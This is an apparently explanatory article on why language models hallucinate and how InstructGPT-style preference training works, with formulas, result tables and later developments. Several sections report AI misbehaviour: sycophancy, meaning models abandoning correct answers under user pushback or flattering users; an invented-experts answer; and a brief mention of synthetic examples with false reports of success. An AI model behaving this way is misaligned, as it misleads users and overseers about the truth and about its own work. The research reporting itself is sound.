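Telling a model that it may decline to answer has less effect without examples or further training. *R-Tuning* (2023) told models in the prompt that they could refuse, then asked them questions that contradicted common sense or mentioned invented concepts. Three pretrained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters refused only 2% to 28% of these questions, depending on the model and the dataset. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), two base Llama 2 models refused about 7% of unanswerable questions, only slightly more often than they refused answerable ones, so their refusals were almost no guide to which questions had answers. Ouyang and colleagues had used a similar instruction with InstructGPT in 2022, telling it to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain.

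A prompt that produces more refusals is useful only if the model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and a cautious prompt makes it decline 30. If it declines at random, it avoids about 12 errors but loses about 18 correct answers. If it could identify its errors perfectly, it would avoid 30 errors and lose no correct answers.

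Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured how well models choose which questions to decline. Their "refusal index" is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They first let a model decline questions, then made it answer the ones it had declined. They also changed the system prompt to make five models more or less cautious. The cautious prompts greatly increased refusals and reduced correct answers. The index changed little on average, although it rose noticeably for Gemma 3 and fell for one Qwen model.

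A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may still do so only when the prompt tells it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all test prompts, the model answered these questions instead of declining, and its accuracy on them dropped to zero.

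### False answers in the prompt

Examples can also teach a model to give false answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets. In the prompts with false labels, each class kept one wrong label throughout. In a toy task, all vegetables, including beets, might be labelled "sport". The researchers also read out the models' predictions partway through the network by switching off the later layers.

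| Model | Correct labels | False labels | False labels, later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

The accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels tended to grow as GPT-J received more examples. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J increasingly chose the same wrong label as the examples, whereas confusion alone would have led to random errors. After 40 examples, it chose this label twice as often as it did without any. Making only half of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with correct labels, and random labels lowered it by 15.

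In GPT-J, the predictions from prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels were similar in the early layers and diverged at about layer 14. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the divergence to attention heads in later layers that copy false labels from similar examples in the prompt. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the gap between the two kinds of prompt by an average of 38.9% and hardly affected accuracy with correct labels.

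One conjecture is that a model can have the right answer internally and still output the wrong one because it imitates the prompt. The GPT-J results partly support this, since its accuracy was 10 points higher before the later layers had their effect, though still far below the 65.5% it reached with correct labels. For GPT-NeoX, the improvement of about one point is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

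These were labels rather than factual statements, and a user might want the model to follow a consistent relabelling. The danger is that a model cannot always distinguish a deliberate rule from a user's mistake. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer whose prompt contains insecure code, which makes the code model Codex more likely to write insecure code. Lin and colleagues tried different prompts on the factual questions in TruthfulQA, including one that encouraged truthful answers.

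### Mistakes that build on earlier mistakes

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so an early mistake can affect the rest of an answer much as a false statement by the user can.

Suppose a model is asked whether 1,009 is prime and answers "No" before doing any calculation. The number is prime, but text that begins with "No" usually goes on to give the factors, so the model might support this answer by claiming that 1,009 is 17 × 59, which is actually 1,003. The model might not make the same mistake if asked about 17 × 59 in a separate question. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can often judge their own answers, which suggests that a separate check might catch some of these errors.

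A nonsense question gives a small example of how the first word of an answer can make an unsupported statement more likely. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 35.91% as the first token and "A" a probability of 17.50%. Choosing the most probable token each time produced the refusal "yo be real". When the tester typed "A" himself, the refusal no longer fitted, and GPT-3 produced the statement that a quoit has two bonks. Sampling would have started an answer with "A" about one time in six.

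The article on the Methodists may contain another case. GPT-3 wrote that the new split would be the second in the Church's history, so the next sentence had to describe the first. GPT-3 gave the right year, 1968, and the right church for a major event in Methodist history, but described a merger as a split. One article isn't enough to show that the first sentence caused this error, since GPT-3 might have described the 1968 event wrongly in any context.

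### When the prompt conflicts with learned associations

A model can follow its prompt too closely or not closely enough. Suppose it has learned that the bridge opened in 1934, and a user supplies the newspaper article that gives the year as 1936. Copying from the article makes "1936" more likely, while the association learned in pretraining makes "1934" more likely. The right answer depends on whether the user wants a summary of the article or the true date. The experiments with flipped labels suggest that neither influence is always stronger, since GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance and some other models mostly followed the prompt.

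*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) studies cases in which a common association leads a model to disregard a decisive detail in the prompt. In one example, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

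In another example, the prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It may choose Einstein because pretraining text links him so strongly to the theory. Hu and colleagues extend the Bayesian account to such choices and derive a bound that, in simplified form, is:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (F_s / F_c) × (C_s / C_c)

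F_s and F_c are the pretraining frequencies of the misleading association and the correct one. C_s and C_c are the probabilities that the model gives each answer once it has selected the corresponding association. Suppose the misleading association is nine times as frequent as the correct one and C_s equals C_c. The odds are then at least about 9 to 1 in favour of Einstein.

This result relies on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the words "did not formulate" would count as evidence. If they were 20 times as likely under the correct reading, the odds would become 9 to 20 and the model would choose Fermi. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the decisive detail, but not why it fails. Hu and colleagues expect this failure mainly when the two cues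 rarely occurred together in pretraining, so that the model never learned how one affects the other.

Their experiments give more direct evidence of such failures. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models had only the candidates' names to choose from. Many models that chose wrongly answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone, so missing knowledge could not explain all the errors.

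On 500 everyday choices like the car wash, Gemini made errors on 3.6%, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The researchers designed these questions as traps, so these rates are poor estimates of how often the models err in ordinary use. But they show that recent models can still overlook a detail plainly in the prompt, and that DeepSeek did so about ten times as often as Gemini.

### Supplying the source text

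When a model lacks a fact, the most direct remedy is to put a text containing it in the prompt. A retrieval system does this automatically by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to the model. Brown and colleagues list one such system, RAG, which searched 21 million documents. It scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, 45.5% on WebQuestions and 68.0% on TriviaQA. The best fine-tuned system that did not retrieve documents, the version of T5 mentioned earlier, scored 7.9, 0.8 and 7.5 points lower.

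GPT-3 without documents still beat RAG on TriviaQA, scoring 71.2%, but it scored only 29.9% on Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues note that Natural Questions tests very fine details from Wikipedia, which a model is least likely to have stored. These systems also differ in size and training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the documents.

GPT-3 can do poorly on reading tests even when the prompt includes the passage. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

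| Test | No examples | Several examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, some questions unanswerable | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| QuAC, questions from a student to a teacher | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

GPT-3 was much less reliable at using a passage than systems trained for the task, and examples in the prompt closed only part of the gap. A correct answer in different words also loses some credit, so not every lost point is a hallucination.

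Pan, Xu and colleagues found that models became worse at choosing which questions to refuse when the supplied text lacked the correct information. They suggest that the models rely too much on cues in the context. This fits the rodeo example from Kadavath and colleagues, in which a relevant Wikipedia article greatly raised a model's predicted chance of answering correctly. That increase was justified, but a passage on the same subject without the needed fact might raise the prediction too.

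A retrieval system can therefore replace one kind of unsupported answer with another if it finds a text that is related to the question but does not answer it. The supplied text can also be wrong, like the newspaper article about the bridge, and a model that summarises it faithfully will repeat the error. A model can also contradict a correct text. The UM News report would have given GPT-3 the membership figure and the fact that the plan still needed approval, but GPT-3 had already contradicted the subtitle in its prompt about who would form the new denomination.

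## How was InstructGPT trained?

GPT-3 often continues an instruction instead of carrying it out, as it did with the moon-landing request. Ouyang and colleagues gave it a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, which was to bake the dish for 20–25 minutes. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments.

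Two of the researchers held a contest to find a few-shot prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes, which are text to put before any user's instruction. The winner was the prefix that led GPT-3 to give the answers that scored highest on the reward model described below.

The prefix improved GPT-3's answers a lot, but labelers, the paid raters who judged the answers, still usually preferred InstructGPT's. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and to prefixed GPT-3's 71% of the time, so the odds in InstructGPT's favour fell from about 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. A longer search might have found a better prefix.

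### The prompts and the labelers

Most of the training prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the first version. The researchers used at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

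| Training step | Prompts | By labelers | By customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The first row overstates the variety of the tasks. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several prompts by varying which examples came before the question. Part of the supervised training therefore consisted of few-shot prompts, so InstructGPT was directly trained to learn in context.

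OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

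The guidelines for the final evaluation define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead. A summary should not add details that are missing from the source, and an answer should not make up facts. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." For most tasks, the guidelines tell labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness.

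When labelers produced the training data, however, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT therefore learned from rankings in which a useful answer with a mistake could rank above a more accurate but less useful one. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training for the opposite order would have raised difficult design questions, such as when a model should refuse a request. They reversed the order for the evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness.

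### Step 1: imitating written answers

In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learns to predict the labelers' answers token by token, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The labeler's answer to the zucchini prompt was a plain list of nine ingredients. After training on thousands of such prompt-answer pairs, the model is far more likely to follow an instruction with an answer than with another instruction or the next step of a recipe. If the labelers' answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, imitating those answers may also teach it to guess.

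The researchers trained the models for 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting labelers' answers outside the training set, which is normally a reason to stop. But the answers the models wrote kept improving, both in reward-model score and in labelers' ratings. This can happen because a prompt can have many good answers, and a model can write one of them while giving a low probability to the labeler's exact words.

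### Step 2: learning to score answers

Next, labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by the supervised models. A ranking of K answers gives one comparison for each pair, or K(K − 1)/2 in total, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers dropped any comparisons that were ties.

The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a new final layer, which outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues trained it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a labeler would prefer:

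P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss for each comparison is −ln P(the answer that the labeler preferred), and the loss for a prompt is the average over all its comparisons. In the paper's notation:

loss(θ) = −1/(K(K−1)/2) × E[ln σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer and r_θ the score. As in the first formula, σ turns a score gap into a probability. E is the sum over each prompt's comparisons, averaged over prompts.

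| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers shifted the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged 0.

OpenAI first trained the reward model on all comparisons shuffled together, and the model overfitted within a single pass through the data. If a prompt had nine answers, each answer appeared in eight comparisons, so the model in effect trained on it eight times. Processing all comparisons from a prompt in one update prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

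To check whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular labelers, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of preferences in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% in the remaining group. The labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

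### Step 3: reinforcement learning

In the last step, the model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how far each update can change the model. Labelers play no part in this step. The model wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

Training maximises this objective:

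E[r_θ(x, y) − β ln(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[ln π_RL(z)]

π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The first average is over prompts x and the model's answers y, and the second is over pieces of pretraining text z. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

The reward r_θ(x, y) pushes the model towards answers that labelers would probably prefer. However, the reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers, so its scores are less reliable for unusual text. A model that only maximises the score may therefore find strange answers that score well but that people dislike.

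The middle term guards against this by penalizing drift from π_SFT. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and the new model makes each one 1.5 times as probable as the supervised model did. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 50 × ln 1.5 = 0.41, so a change that raises the reward by 1 still improves the total. If each token became five times as probable, the penalty would be 1.61, and the same gain in reward would not make up for it. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β at 2. The best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

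The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. The researchers added it after noticing that reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several standard tests. They used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote. Even so, reinforcement learning with this term took only 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

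None of the three terms measures truth directly. If InstructGPT writes that the bridge from the earlier examples opened in 1931, it loses reward only if the reward model scores that answer lower than "1934". The reward model has 6 billion parameters, so it probably stores fewer opening years than the 175-billion-parameter model it is scoring. It can still give higher scores to answers that look careful or that stick to a text in the prompt.

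### What the labelers preferred

Labelers liked the answers of the models trained with reinforcement learning most, followed by those of the supervised model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison measured how well the models followed customers' instructions, and a small model does not gain a large one's knowledge by learning to answer in the right form.

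The comparison could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. First, the judges might have preferred its answers because it had been trained on their preferences, so the researchers also hired labelers who had produced no training data. Those labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same two vendors as the original judges. Second, customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results were not significantly different on prompts written for GPT-3.

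Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether existing instruction datasets would have worked as well. FLAN and T0 turn public language datasets, such as quizzes and classification tests, into instructions with answers. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions were about as good as GPT-3 with the prefix, and slightly worse than the supervised model, which had trained on only 13,000 prompts.

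One likely reason is that customers wanted help with different tasks from those in FLAN and T0. About 57% of their prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score automatically. The comparison shows the value of training on the kind of prompt that users send, but it does not show that the FLAN and T0 data are worse in general, since InstructGPT's training and test prompts came from the same source.

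### Losses on standard tests

Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term made GPT-3 worse at several public tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored without examples (before the arrow) and with them (after the arrow). DROP's questions require some reasoning about a passage, such as working out which age group in a town is the second largest. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP use F1, the word-overlap score, and translation uses BLEU.

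| Test | GPT-3 | Without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 → 69.8 | 43.7 → 52.0 | 59.9 → 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 → 35.3 | 13.1 → 27.8 | 15.2 → 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 → 39.9 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 34.3 → 36.8 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD 2.0 and translation, but little of it on DROP when the prompt had no examples. Strengthening the penalty for drift instead did not restore the scores in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even at 100 times the usual size, and it lowered the reward.

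InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP by 12.3 points without examples in the prompt, but by only 1.9 with them, which suggests that it had kept most of GPT-3's ability on the task. Part of the gap without examples may come from style, since a correct answer written as a full sentence scores lower against a short reference answer such as "25 to 44".

### The models that customers used

OpenAI said in its announcement that the models it sold under the InstructGPT name were trained with the same human feedback as those in the paper, but by a slightly different method. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, davinci-002 was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on human-written answers and high-scoring model answers, and davinci-003 added a reward model and PPO. A comment on the post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cites a similar description from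 OpenAI and says the model answers used were those rated 7 out of 7.

Text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels well in the tests by Wei and colleagues, had not gone through reinforcement learning, the third step of InstructGPT's training. That result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of this step.

### Instruction training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still fine-tune on good answers and then optimise against some measure of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents InstructGPT's three steps as the standard pipeline, but adds that companies now rarely run it once and instead keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts.

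Other models increasingly provide the answers and judgements. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes fine-tuning ChatGPT's models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with many reward signals. These signals are hard to balance. In April 2025, OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. It believes that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

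Some developers avoid training a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. People did not need to rank the answers in many of its DPO pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it.

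Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known answer or run tests. The objective in *DéjàQ* (2026) is a reward minus a penalty for drift, like the first two terms of InstructGPT's, but the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training when training models for reasoning and agent tasks.

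Large developers also split the work between specialised models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained separate experts in five areas, including instruction following, and merged their weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists that serve as teachers for a single final model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses one larger model as the teacher to give feedback on each token of the smaller model's own answers. Reinforcement learning then combines human-preference rewards with automatic checks and task success. Meta also used automated judges to remove synthetic training examples that contained hallucinations or false reports of success, so that the smaller model would not imitate them.

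## Which errors did InstructGPT make less often, and which remained or appeared?

InstructGPT added invented information to 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues present this as evidence that human feedback made the model more truthful. However, these tasks made up only a small part of customers' requests, and the model invented information less often before reinforcement learning than after it.

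### Where the 21% comes from

In the final evaluation, labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task, met the constraints in the instruction or contained a hallucination. The 21% and 41% are the shares of closed-domain answers that labelers marked as containing a hallucination, so they don't measure how many details each answer invented.

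The test had few closed-domain prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues pooled the results of the 1.3-, 6- and 175-billion-parameter models. The 21% is therefore not the rate for the largest InstructGPT. For example, if each model produced the same number of answers, rates of 33%, 20% and 10% would also average 21%.

Part of GPT-3's 41% hallucination rate may come from its failures to follow instructions. If GPT-3 continues an article instead of summarising it, the continuation will almost certainly contain new information, which a labeler judging it as a summary has to mark as invented. Some of the drop to 21% may therefore reflect better instruction-following rather than greater faithfulness to the source.

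Ouyang and colleagues also sorted customers' prompts by type. Summarisation made up 4.2%, closed question answering 2.6% and extraction 1.9%, or 8.7% in total. Rewriting, at 6.6%, might also count as closed-domain, but the paper doesn't list it as an example. Open questions, which come with no source text, made up 12.4%, and InstructGPT's 21% hallucination rate doesn't include factual errors in its answers to them.

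### Reinforcement learning brought some inventions back

OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT includes a table with results for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. These results are also pooled across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

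OpenAI does not explain why InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17.2% here and 21% in the paper. Supervised training to imitate the labelers' answers had cut GPT-3's rate by about four-fifths. By either figure, reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate, undoing more than a quarter of that reduction. The paper also charts the supervised model's rate, but its text compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3.

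One likely cause is that labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they ranked answers for training.

Length may also affect how often summaries contain inventions. If each sentence has a 4% chance of containing one, a two-sentence summary has a 7.8% chance of containing at least one, and a five-sentence summary has an 18.5% chance. A model that learned to write longer answers could therefore have a much higher rate even if its sentences were no more likely to contain inventions. This is only a possible explanation, since the published rates are not adjusted for length.

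On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The supervised model scored slightly below GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored about twice as high as either. Whether human feedback reduces or increases hallucination therefore depends on the test.

### How large was the gain on TruthfulQA?

The introduction to the InstructGPT preprint says that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but the results section, which relies on human judges, calls the improvements "small but significant". In the later NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues changed the introduction to say only "more often". They also thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

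The automatic scores come from language models trained to grade whether answers are true and whether they are informative. The original "twice as often" claim is probably based on these scores, because they show a very large gain for the biggest model. The human result is a better guide to the size of the improvement.

In one exception, human judges rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. A small model may have learned the true answers to fewer of these questions, so the training would have less knowledge to bring out, but Ouyang and colleagues do not test this.

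TruthfulQA might also have exaggerated the improvement, since its creators chose some of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly. InstructGPT was still significantly more truthful and informative on the other questions, though its lead was a couple of percentage points smaller.

Ouyang and colleagues then told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. TruthfulQA counts this reply as true but uninformative. According to the paper, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to give this reply instead of confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

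The automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models complicate that account. In the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that were true, and the second is the percentage that were both true and informative. "Examples" means six questions with answers.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 28.4 / 25.1 | 51.5 / 27.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 | 71.2 / 68.9 |
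| "No comment" instruction | 57.0 / 22.6 | 66.5 / 25.7 | 87.9 / 38.2 | 81.5 / 49.4 |
| Both | 43.8 / 24.2 | 85.2 / 20.6 | 94.4 / 58.8 | 61.0 / 31.5 |

The model trained without the pretraining term behaved as the paper describes. When the prompt had both the examples and the instruction, false answers fell from 24.5% to 5.6%, and true but uninformative ones rose from almost none to 35.6%. InstructGPT itself, trained with that term, gave more false answers with both than with the examples alone (39.0% against 28.8%), though it did benefit from the instruction alone. The graders' known errors make it risky to conclude much from this, but permission to decline evidently did not help every version with every prompt.

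When the supervised model was given only the examples, nearly half of its true answers contained no useful information. If it was equally reserved when summarising, that would help explain the low rate of invented information in its summaries.

### Why eat socks after meditating?

Ouyang and colleagues published two questions they had chosen to illustrate errors InstructGPT still made. They did not pick among the model's answers.

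The first question was why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 generated the answer that eating socks lets you taste "the essence of enlightenment", followed by more questions and answers about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT's output began with a statement that there was no clear answer but that many theories might explain the need. One theory, supposedly held by "some experts", was that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The rest of the output was that hard scientific evidence was lacking and that the importance of eating socks was up to each individual.

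Both models accepted the false premise that people should eat socks. Reinforcement learning therefore did not introduce this error, but it did change how the error looks. GPT-3's reply reads like a joke, while InstructGPT's reads like a balanced answer and cites experts who do not exist. The cautious phrases in InstructGPT's reply don't make it more accurate, because they express doubt only about which theory is right.

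Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few prompts with false premises, so the models did not learn to handle them. This fits the earlier experiments, in which including a few in the prompt got GPT-3 to reject most new nonsense questions. It also fits InstructGPT's training, where nearly all the prompts were sensible requests and the best response was to carry them out.

### What happens to the pumpkin?

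The second question was what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT first wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the distance. It then gave some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to "completely obliterating it".

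InstructGPT's answer is far better than GPT-3's, since everything in it is at least defensible. But a useful answer would start with the fact that the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about uncertainty. Labelers may have favoured hedged answers in general, which the reward model then learned to score higher.

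A reward model can easily detect a hedge, since phrases like "there is no way to accurately predict" vary little between answers, but judging whether the hedge is justified requires knowledge of the subject. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to hedge without teaching it when a hedge is justified. In the sock and pumpkin answers, InstructGPT hedged in the wrong places.

Ouyang and colleagues believed that adversarial data collection could greatly reduce both problems. In this method, people search for prompts that make the model fail, and developers add those prompts, paired with better answers, to the training data.

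### GPT-3's and InstructGPT's errors compared

InstructGPT met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3, but it did worse when an instruction combined several. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. If each film independently had a 90% chance of meeting all the conditions, the whole list would be right about 35% of the time. Including a film from 1942 would both break a constraint and be a factual error. InstructGPT also had trouble writing summaries with a set number of sentences, and it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

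| Error | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the request | Often continued the prompt, for example with more requests | Usually attempted the task | Much less common |
| Adding to a source | 41% of closed-domain answers | 21% | About half as common, but more common than after supervised training alone |
| Stating false facts | Repeated many misconceptions | Repeated somewhat fewer, except in the smallest model | Slightly less common |
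| Accepting a false premise | Explained why to eat socks | Did the same, in a more serious tone | Remained |
| Hedging needlessly | Gave a confident, absurd answer about the pumpkin | Called the outcome unpredictable | Appeared |
| Breaking constraints | Often | Less often, but still with several at once | Reduced |

Labelers measured how often the models ignored requests, added information that wasn't in the source and broke constraints. But Ouyang and colleagues give only examples of errors involving false premises and hedging, so the paper doesn't show how common these errors were. They also note that GPT-3 might have answered better with a prompt that put it in a question-answering mode.

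The table also doesn't show that one error can replace another. Ouyang and colleagues showed both models a short program for calculating binomial coefficients and asked what a list called C was for. GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice exercise with four options. InstructGPT explained the list in fluent prose, but the explanation was not quite correct. This mistake is harder to notice than GPT-3's failure to answer, because the reader has to understand the program to see it.

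### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

A person who asks about eating socks at least implies that it is a good idea. Agreeing with this may be a form of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. If labelers prefer answers that agree with the user, preference training could make such agreement more common.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged this way. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

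To look for a cause, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

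Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's preference model, which had the same role as InstructGPT's reward model. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared the model's scores for three kinds of answer. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

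The crowd workers who judged these answers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. Labelers who cannot tell which answer is true have to go by how convincing each one sounds, so they would reward confident falsehoods even if they had no wish to flatter anyone.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

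Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for agreement into frequent agreement. With InstructGPT's objective, leaving out the pretraining term, the best possible policy is:

π_RL(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

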